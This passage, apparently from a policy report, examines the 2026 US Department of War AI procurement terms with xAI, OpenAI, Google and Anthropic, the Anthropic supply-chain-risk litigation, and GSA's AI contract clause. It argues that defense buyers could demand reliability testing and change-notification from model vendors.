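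### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth set out what he wanted from AI vendors in a strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. The department issued two other memoranda the same day, and the three together set a wartime pace for adopting AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend.

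Five of his orders affect what the department asks of vendors.

| Order | Deadline | More safety, less, or something else? | Did officials carry it out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services | 180 days (8 July 2026) | Something else: it widens what the department may do with a model | Yes for xAI, OpenAI and Google; unclear for other AI contracts |
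| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 90 days (9 April 2026) | Something else: a new test, aimed at ideological slant | Unclear |
| Deploy new models within 30 days of public release | None | Probably less, because it shortens the time for testing | Unclear |
| Create a board that can waive non-statutory requirements | None | Potentially less, because testing rules are among those it could waive | Unclear |
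| Redefine "responsible AI" | Immediate | Less emphasis on testing, more on freedom of use | Yes on paper; the effect on older policies is unclear |

An "any lawful use" clause removes one protection against unreliable models, because a vendor can no longer forbid by contract a task it knows its model does badly. The department has to discover the weakness itself or rely on the vendor to mention it.

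The objectivity benchmarks are the only new test of model behavior in the memorandum. Hegseth made them "a primary procurement criterion", which shows that the department was willing to base purchases on test results. He was concerned about ideological "tuning" that stops a model from answering truthfully. Evaluators might test for this by asking 500 factual questions on politically contested subjects and counting the false answers. That would measure one kind of reliability, but a model with a perfect score could still misread a supply table or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document.

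The 30-day target is also a primary procurement criterion. It could improve safety when a new model fixes an old one's faults. But the 30 days have to cover both security approval and testing, and the department had needed months of security tests before it approved ChatGPT for unclassified work. If approval took 25 days, evaluators would have five left to find out where the new model fails. They could run several thousand automated questions, if those were already written. The target also weakens the department's bargaining position, because a vendor knows that officials are under pressure not to delay its model for long.

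The new Barrier Removal Board was to meet monthly under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where he wanted officials to eliminate blockers. The department's five AI principles and its toolkits are policy, not law, so the board could presumably waive any requirement based on them. The memorandum doesn't distinguish between dropping a test that repeats another and dropping the only test. A testing clause in a vendor's agreement would offer somewhat better protection, but a buyer can also waive a promise made for its own benefit.

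Hegseth titled his passage on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under the 2020 principles, responsible AI had included testing a system in each defined use throughout its life. The passage covers ideological tuning and vendors' usage policies but doesn't mention testing. It directs the CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum, but it doesn't revoke the principles. A rule that models must work reliably in their defined uses would not obviously conflict with the memorandum.

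Two other parts of the memorandum affect the department's leverage. One tells program managers to buy systems whose components other companies can replace, which would make it cheaper to drop a model that fails a test. The other says that future funding should depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and on its "mission impact". Use is much easier to measure than mission impact, but usage figures don't measure errors.

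### What each vendor accepted and kept

The department began pressing for unrestricted use before Hegseth wrote the memorandum. In fall 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, it told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes this among the undisputed facts. Anthropic's policy for the department was already looser than its commercial one, and by January the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

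The other three companies faced the same demand when they negotiated to put their models on classified networks.

| Company | What it accepted | What it kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, February 2026 | All lawful use | No retained limit is publicly known |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | "All lawful purposes" | Three stated red lines, cloud-only deployment and control of its own safeguards |
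| Google, April 2026 | "Any lawful government purpose", and a duty to help adjust safety filters on request | Wording against some surveillance and weapons uses, with no veto |
| Anthropic, no agreement | The removal of most restrictions | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

xAI's terms are the simplest. A defense official confirmed its classified deal to Axios on 23 February, four days before the deadline that Hegseth gave Anthropic.

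In June 2025, OpenAI said that all the department's uses had to comply with its usage policies, but the contract wording it published on 28 February 2026 allows "all lawful purposes". The company also listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

The published clauses are narrower than the red lines. For instance, one bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it creates no separate requirement for human control. OpenAI says the contract locks in today's laws and policies on weapons and surveillance, even if the government later changes them. The wording partly supports this, since it cites the January 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but the general reference to department policy is undated.

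OpenAI relies more on technical controls than on these clauses. It runs the model in the cloud rather than on devices such as drones. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and other safeguards around the model), and OpenAI staff with security clearances are involved in the work. These controls let OpenAI watch for forbidden uses, but they also let it change the system after the department has tested it. None of the published clauses requires OpenAI to give notice of changes or allow a new test.

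One sentence in the released contract text requires AI used in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions before deployment. This is closer to a safety condition than most of the released text, but it restates the department's own directive, sets no pass mark and doesn't make OpenAI responsible for the result.

On 2 March, OpenAI published further wording that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The company said intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use its services. The two sides had not formally signed the revision by the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The department therefore seems to have been willing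 to discuss surveillance limits with a vendor that had accepted its main clause.

Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google amended its existing contract on 27 April. Under the reported terms, Google's system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The details come from The Information, a technology news site that saw the terms before the public did.

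Google's duty to adjust safety settings also makes its deal more permissive than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The department could use this duty to ask for stricter filters, for example to stop a model from giving medical doses it often gets wrong. Given its other demands, the department seems more likely to ask for looser ones.

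Google could still turn down a project. It withdrew from the department's $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review, and the department signed the classified deal with it two months later. Declining one project seems to have caused much less trouble than insisting on a limit that applied to every project.

On 1 May, the department announced agreements to put products from SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services on classified networks, and it added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The agreements cover "lawful operational use" at impact levels 6 and 7, the latter for more sensitive classified work, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*. In that announcement, the department praises the variety of suppliers and gives usage figures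 for GenAI.mil, but it mentions no test that a model had to pass, though the agreements could still contain one.

The eight companies with agreements were also not all competing for the same job. Amazon Web Services and Oracle are primarily cloud companies in this market, and Nvidia is best known for chips. The department had more ways to run AI than before, but fewer frontier models were competing for its work than the number of agreements suggests.

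### The pressure on Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. As part of his argument, Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

A buyer and a vendor can settle that kind of disagreement with a test. The department and Anthropic could have agreed, for example, that the restriction would lapse once Claude passed a realistic trial run by independent evaluators. No such proposal from either side appears in the court's account of the talks. A trial would not have helped resolve their disagreement over surveillance, where Anthropic objected mainly to what the law allowed.

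Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the department's partners. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

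The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to it. They make more sense as bargaining tactics. The government eventually chose to exclude the company.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

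On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." U.S. District Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found this email hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that the company was an unacceptable security threat. The department could reply that the threat came largely from Anthropic's terms and that a new contract would have removed it. But that would imply the designation was at least partly a way to get the contract.

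Michael's reasons for the designation included safety concerns. In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation or alter its behavior, and that the model could contain hidden biases or "backdoors", meaning secret ways to control it. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access or change a model once the department had deployed it, and the department did not rebut this evidence. Anthropic had to supply a new model to update Claude.

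According to the same evidence, the department and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. This is the most specific public account of the department testing one of the four companies' models before deployment, but the vendor that gave it was trying to win a case and included no scores. Still, the department did not explain in its official record why such tests would miss the faults Michael feared. It also did not say which milder measures it had considered, though stricter testing was an obvious option.

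The department argues that an elected government, not a supplier, decides how the military may lawfully use its tools. A vendor's veto could leave troops without a system they depend on. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a vendor's control creates uncertainty during operations.

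The companies argue that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. On this view, punishing a supplier for refusing goes well beyond choosing a different one. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another vendor. OpenAI agreed to the department's clause but told the government it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

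### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41 covers manipulation by "any person", a term much easier to apply to an American company in a contract dispute.

In California, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. She ruled on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). According to a passage quoted by the radio station WFMD, her injunction restored the situation that existed before the government acted but left officials free to take other lawful steps.

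On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). The judges weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

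At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could simply have declined to buy Claude, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

Lin gave her final decision first, on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under section 3252. She found that the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic had no basis in that law. She also noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose its own AI vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the government was expected to appeal. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael soon announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk.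 He was right, because the other designation was still in force.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had good reason to doubt whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not to punish it for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

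The courts also differed over what the evidence showed. Katsas noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. Lin found that in one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

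On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The full court does not appear to have decided by early December.

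For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin rejected the broader attempt to make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

If the appeals ruling stands, the department could also use it to demand safety. For example, if a vendor insisted on the right to alter a deployed model without notice, officials could call a ban on such changes an essential term. The law is about sabotage and manipulation, so it would be a poor fit for ordinary inaccuracy, such as a model that gets 5 percent of its summaries wrong without anyone having manipulated it.

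### What the pressure obtained

The department got three of the four companies to accept its main clause. The punishment of Anthropic can explain only part of this, because xAI had already agreed and OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the punishment, after talks that must have started earlier. Google signed two months later on terms reportedly more favorable to the department than OpenAI's. Fear of similar treatment may have influenced Google, but a senior official had already predicted in February that the company would accept the clause.

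The clause's effect on what the military could do is less clear. OpenAI said the department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. If so, removing a vendor's ban on it gave the department little new freedom in practice. The department gained more in authority, because a vendor that accepts "any lawful use" has less room to object when officials decide that a new use is lawful.

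The department gained much less by pressuring Anthropic. The company had already agreed in ordinary negotiations to drop most of its restrictions. The department used the ultimatum to try to remove the last two, but failed, even though Anthropic stood to lose far more than the 2025 contract. The company told the appeals court that cancellations might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

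As a result of the attempt, the department began moving off Claude in wartime and missed its six-month deadline, and a federal court ruled that the government had broken the law. The attempt may also have made other suppliers warier. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded, though the CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

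The government also continued to want Anthropic's technology. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity capabilities. Lin cited this as evidence against the claim that officials truly feared sabotage. It also shows the limits of the department's leverage, since the department cannot easily boycott a company whose next product the government needs.

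The department could therefore get companies that wanted its business to change their terms, and it could hurt a company that refused, but it could not make that company agree. It used this power mostly to demand speed and freedom of use. The missing or redacted parts of the agreements, such as OpenAI's "System Oversight" section, may contain a testing requirement, but Hegseth did not ask vendors for one in either his memorandum or his ultimatum.

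The department could have asked for notice before each model update and a chance to repeat its tests, either during its three months of negotiations with Anthropic over two restrictions or when it reopened OpenAI's and Google's agreements to add classified work. It would probably have given up little by asking. OpenAI and Google were making larger concessions at the time, and Anthropic was already supplying models that the department tested before use.

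## Can defense buyers demand more than civilian agencies?

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's shared buying, adopted a contract clause in autumn 2026 that requires AI vendors to report harmful changes to their models. The clause also lets the government test the models and stop using them. No published part of the four defense agreements gives the Pentagon rights as broad as these.

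The Pentagon has at least as much leverage as civilian agencies. It has more freedom to write its own contract terms, and it imposes stricter security requirements.

### What each buyer may legally demand

The department can put almost any lawful term into an OT agreement, but its negotiators have to think to include it. Civilian agencies mostly buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies some protections automatically. Its standard clause for commercial products has long let the government test what a vendor delivers before accepting it, and end the contract if the vendor fails to perform. The clause also requires the vendor to warrant that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract.

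Suppose an agency buys a model to summarize benefit claims, and the model leaves the claimant's income out of one summary in 20. Under the standard clause, the agency would have a good case for rejecting the product, even without a negotiated error rate. Under an OT agreement, the department would have the same case only if its negotiators had included a similar clause. They may have done so in the four agreements, but the published passages contain no such wording.

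The regulation also steers civilian buyers toward the terms that commercial customers normally get, so an official who wants an unusual reliability test may have to justify it. A defense official negotiating an OT agreement does not start from that default.

Defense and civilian buyers can both use more than one form of contract. NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services can also sign other transaction (OT) agreements, and the Defense Department makes most of its purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its own supplement to it.

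Civilian agencies share some of the department's power to exclude a supplier, because one of the two laws it used against Anthropic is available to the head of any executive agency. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes the appeals court's reading of that law as broad, and suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. A civilian agency could presumably rely on the same reading.

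### The White House rules for civilian purchases

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has issued three memoranda that set AI rules for agencies, the first two in April 2025.

M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI, created a single "high-impact" category for uses that could affect people's rights or safety, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterward and arrange for human oversight. Officials can waive these practices but must publicly report and justify each waiver, as the National Law Review notes. The 2024 framework for national security systems gave outsiders much less chance of seeing such decisions.

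OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) tells agencies to track the performance of the AI they buy and to manage its risks. According to the OECD's summary, it applies to contracts advertised from 30 September 2025 onward, so the four defense awards and GSA's first deals with the same companies were too early to be covered.

The third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is the most demanding for vendors. It requires agencies to include contract terms on two principles in every new purchase of a large language model. The principles are "truth-seeking", which means that a model should give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. Vought, the director of OMB, issued the memorandum to carry out President Trump's July 2025 order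 against "woke AI".

Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model card or similar document. A model card typically summarizes a model's training, the risks its developer found, and its test scores. An agency can request more, such as bias test results and scores for honesty and accuracy, if its planned use calls for it. Where practicable, it should avoid making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

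Vought also told agencies to make the relevant terms "material to eligibility and payment", so they could end the contract of a vendor that refused to correct a violation. The terms are therefore a kind of safety condition, but a weak one, because OMB set no minimum standard for either principle and a vendor could meet much of the documentation requirement with papers it already publishes.

The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles*, a May 2026 letter, passes the requirement on to the department's buyers. OMB's memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the OMB director extends it.

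These rules cover only some of the department's AI use. M-26-04 covers military departments, so a defense office that buys a chatbot to answer payroll questions isn't exempt just because it's military. But all three memoranda exclude national security systems, which include any system for classified information. When the department moved OpenAI's models onto classified networks in February 2026, that use fell outside the rules.

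Vought encouraged agencies to apply the two principles to national security systems where practicable, leaving the decision to them. He also pointed them to existing policies for those systems, including the department's 2022 responsible-AI pathway. The White House therefore still treated the pathway as current in December 2025, a month before Hegseth redefined responsible AI.

It is also unclear whether M-26-04 applies to OT agreements. Vought wrote it for the "procurement" of language models, and an OT agreement is not legally a procurement contract. The department's lawyers could use that distinction to keep even an unclassified prototype out of the memo's scope.

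### From $1 deals to a standard clause

GSA first bargained over price. In August and September 2025 it announced deals with all four companies that had won the Pentagon awards. OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1 per agency, Google 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. GSA made its Anthropic deal available to other federal agencies and, pending their approval, to members of Congress and the judiciary (GSA 2025).

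An agency that pays $1 can't put much pressure on a vendor by withholding payment. Its leverage comes from what the vendor hopes to sell later, once thousands of employees are used to the product. GSA could have asked for tests in return for that opportunity, but the announced benefit was the discount.

The price has since become more realistic. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that GSA's expanded deal offers agencies 40 percent off token-based use of Claude, with no minimum purchase. Developers measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. If an agency finds a model unreliable, it can now stop sending it work, and the vendor immediately loses revenue.

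GSA began work on common contract terms in early 2026 with a draft clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It took comments on that draft and on a second one in June, but industry was still unhappy in August. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics, with objections to the "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

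The agency issued the final text at the end of September, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", an approved departure from GSA's normal rules that lets officials use a clause before the formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the main terms on model behavior:

- The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses.
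- It may suspend use of a model at any time.
- The vendor must report, within seven calendar days, a material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias, or makes outputs less accurate or truthful.
- The vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective.

The clause also covers the replacement of one model by another. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), it combines notice of the change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. Zava recommends that private companies copy this structure, but notes that they can't assume they have GSA's bargaining power. The Pentagon could assume it has at least as much bargaining power as GSA.

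| Subject | Four defense agreements, published text | GSA's 2025 discount deals | GSA's final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | A testing task for OpenAI in a disputed document, with no pass mark | No test announced as a condition of sale | The government may test, and may suspend use |
| Documentation | Briefings on model performance | The vendor's usual documents, unless an agency asks for more | Documentation and testing methods on request |
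| Incident reporting | None visible | None announced | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause, seven days for a harmful model change |
| Data | Vendors may receive mission briefings and benchmark data; limits on reuse are not visible | The vendor's terms for business customers, as far as is known | Service providers get access only as far as the contract requires |
| Security | The department approves the hosting system separately | Each agency approves the product separately | Vendors must safeguard government data, including records that reveal how the government works |
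| Permitted use | OpenAI's policies at first, then "all lawful purposes" on classified networks | The vendor's usage policy, as far as is known | The clause overrides conflicting vendor terms |

The 72-hour deadline and the rule about conflicting terms come from the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

GSA's clause contains a safety condition by the standard applied to the defense agreements, but a weak one. The government can test a model and stop deploying it if the results are poor. But GSA has set no error rate that triggers a suspension, so an official who likes the product can overlook a bad score. Any customer without a minimum purchase commitment can stop using a product anyway. The permission to test and the vendor's duty to report changes are probably more valuable, because the customer would otherwise depend on the vendor's goodwill for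 both.

The seven-day deadline also lets a vendor change a model up to a week before telling the agency. If the vendor weakened the model's guardrails, an agency sending it 10,000 prompts a day could receive 70,000 answers before the notice arrived. The vendor is also the first to judge whether a change is "material".

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported tests for bias but objected that "unsolicited ideological content", which the government may also test for, could mean almost anything (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). Officials could use a vague test to punish a vendor for its politics. A narrower test, with the questions and pass mark set in advance, would be fairer to vendors and more useful to the agency.

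GSA and the department also made a very similar demand, with different results. The first draft of GSA's clause would have let the government use a vendor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", but GSA had pulled back from this by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The department got three of its four vendors to accept similar wording. It was dealing with companies one at a time and had shown what could happen to one that refused, while GSA was drafting a single clause for the whole market and had invited public comment. The defense buyer did obtain more in this case, though the gain was in how freely it could use the AI.

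Some defense purchases may also be covered by the civilian terms. GSA planned to add the clause in November 2026 to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that defense offices also use. A defense office that ordered a chatbot from the catalog could then have clearer testing rights than the CDAO has under the published text of the $200 million agreements.

### What the department imposes in cybersecurity

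The department has shown in cybersecurity that it can make suppliers meet a standard. The three-level Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires contractors to show that they protect government information on their own computers.

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Non-public details of a federal contract | 15 basic practices, such as limiting who can log in | The contractor, every year |
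| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110, from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard | Usually an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Similar information that skilled foreign hackers are likely to target | The same 110, plus 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

The department first states the required level in its request for bids. A contractor then identifies which of its systems will hold the information, puts the protections in place and undergoes the assessment. At level 2, a firm that scores at least 88 out of 110 can receive conditional status and has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements, although some requirements can't be deferred.

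The results go into a department database, and a senior person at the company must affirm every year that it still complies. A false statement can lead to a fraud case. The contracting officer checks the database before making an award, and a firm without the required status is ineligible. Main contractors must also ensure their subcontractors qualify.

The department estimated in 2025 that the program would eventually cover about 338,000 companies, and that just over a third of them would need an outside assessment. The requirement began to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025, mostly as self-assessments. The schedule called for outside assessments at level 2 a year later, level 3 assessments in November 2027 and full coverage in November 2028.

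Contractors had to meet the same 110 requirements by the end of 2017, but they vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently doing what they had promised. Certification did not reach contracts until 2025. The current arrangement for frontier AI resembles that early system, because the department learns about a model's weaknesses mostly from the company that sells it.

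It is too early to tell whether certification has reduced the theft of military data, and small firms complain about the cost. The department estimated that an outside level 2 assessment would cost a small company roughly $100,000. But the program is a success as a test of what a defense buyer can impose, because companies have to comply or lose the work.

Frontier AI developers might respond differently because the 2025 agreements were worth a tiny share of their revenue, while many of the 338,000 companies depend on defense work. Cloud security is a closer comparison because Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't depend on the Pentagon either. They still accepted its conditions.

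Defense buyers clearly demand more than civilian agencies on cloud security. Civilian agencies use a program called FedRAMP. The Defense Department has a similar one that builds on FedRAMP's requirements and adds its own for more sensitive data. To host defense data, a cloud provider first documents its security controls, and an accredited outside assessor tests them. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network, then reviews the evidence and grants a provisional authorization at a particular impact level. The office that wants to use the service must then approve its own system, and the provider has to keep reporting on its security.

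An AI company can seek approval itself or run its model inside a cloud that is already approved. Either way, the department can refuse to connect a product until that product qualifies, as it did with ChatGPT.

The cloud companies may have found these demands easier to accept because banks and hospitals also want secure hosting, so the Pentagon did not have to cover the whole cost. Reliability testing should have the same advantage, since a hospital that buys a model to summarize patient records cares about omissions for much the same reason an intelligence analyst does.

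### What model safety lacks

The security programs depend on a written standard, qualified assessors and the exclusion of suppliers that fail. Officials don't have to renegotiate the standard for every purchase. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), for example, lists the information-security and supply-chain rules that contracting officers "must use". The officials who signed the four AI agreements had no comparable rules on how reliable a model should be.

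NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the closest thing to a general standard, but it is voluntary and sets no passing scores. The Pentagon's own principle that AI should be "reliable" doesn't set a maximum error rate either.

A single standard for model safety would be harder to write than one for cybersecurity. An assessor can check whether a company requires a second form of identification at login, regardless of what the company makes. But a model's reliability varies by task, so one certificate could not cover every use.

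The department could avoid much of this by standardizing the test procedure but setting a separate pass mark for each use. It might require at least 300 realistic test cases for routine office work and at least 3,000 for work that could affect someone's safety, and have an independent team run the larger test. The office buying the model would set the maximum error rate before seeing any results. Vendors would then know what to expect, and officials would find it harder to lower the pass mark for a favored product.

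Assessors are also scarce. CAISI doesn't certify models for particular jobs, and the department's own responsible-AI office was too small to do so in early 2026. A proposal in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have the department designate federally funded research centers as third-party assessors of the standards for evaluating frontier AI, on the grounds that a body that both writes the standards and verifies compliance has nobody to catch its errors. CMMC avoids this problem at level 2, where the outside assessors check companies against a standard they did not write.

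The Pentagon has already excluded one AI company, Anthropic, for refusing a contract term. But no public record shows it excluding any of the four companies because a model failed a reliability test. OMB's written instructions go further, telling civilian agencies to make a model's truthfulness and neutrality conditions of eligibility and payment.

Even cybersecurity requirements don't all carry over automatically to an OT agreement. The CMMC clause, for example, is part of the department's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so it doesn't apply unless the agreement includes it. Cloud authorization applies whatever kind of contract the vendor has signed, because it controls access to the network. Vendors would find a reliability requirement hardest to avoid if the department attached it to cloud authorization. A model would then need both a security authorization and a test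 result for its intended use before anyone could switch it on.

### Secrecy, urgency and pooled demand

A defense buyer with strong leverage might still get worse terms than a civilian agency, because few people get to read them. GSA published its drafts, held a listening session and received more than 75 comments over the summer. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for deciding which government data needed protection, and GSA included a very similar test in the final clause. The comparable defense terms became public only after a lawsuit, with much of the text blacked out. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told The Intercept that the public "deserves insight into how and under what constraints" the department uses the technology.

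Secrecy can also help a buyer. A company might give the department test results or early access to a model that it wouldn't offer if other customers could read the agreement and ask for the same. The redacted passages may contain such concessions. But the department could still disclose that a test exists, as it already does with impact levels.

After public comment, GSA's clause became weaker in some ways and stronger in others. The vendor now has to make only "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model is factual. But the final version also removes a limit in the June draft, which would have let the government suspend a model only until the vendor had dealt with its performance problems.

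Urgency is a better argument for setting different standards for defense. If analysts working by hand identify 80 percent of incoming threats correctly and a model identifies 90 percent, a rule requiring 99 percent would deny them a useful tool. It makes more sense to compare the model with the method it would replace, including the kinds of mistakes each makes. That still requires a test, but a few hundred past cases with known answers might be enough for a first decision.

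Civilian agencies also bought first and set terms later, though they faced no wartime pressure. GSA's first deals came about 14 months before its clause took effect. In the meantime, employees across the government could use the models under whatever terms each agency had managed to add. The general rush to adopt AI may therefore explain more about the 2025 defense agreements than military urgency does.

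Civilian agencies may make up for their smaller budgets by pooling demand. Suppose a reliability test would cost a vendor $3 million, and the vendor would earn $200,000 in profit from each of 30 agencies. No single agency could make the test worthwhile, but together they would bring in $6 million. They could also share the results, at least for common tasks such as summarizing regulations, so the vendor wouldn't have to run 30 versions of the same test.

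Pooling also unites opponents. Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the entire clause, and an industry group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, warned that parts of the final version could still keep technology companies out of the government market. At least one company, Anthropic, was not deterred, and GSA announced its expanded deal within about a week of the clause taking effect.

The department pooled demand by putting several models on a single portal for more than a million users. It could require the same test for every model on that portal. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the terms of its February 2026 agreement to all AI companies, so at least one vendor has already favored common terms. A company should also find a test easier to accept if it knows its rivals have to take it too.

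## Which rules made since the awards could put testing conditions into defense contracts?

Congress or the president could also require a common test for every vendor. Two of the rules they have made on military AI since the awards could apply to vendors through their contracts. Under section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the department must impose security requirements on AI suppliers. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for contract clauses that stop vendors from changing a military model without the government's approval. Neither sets a minimum accuracy for models.

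Most of the other rules tell officials to write a policy, a framework or a testing method, but let those officials decide whether vendors ever have to pass a test.

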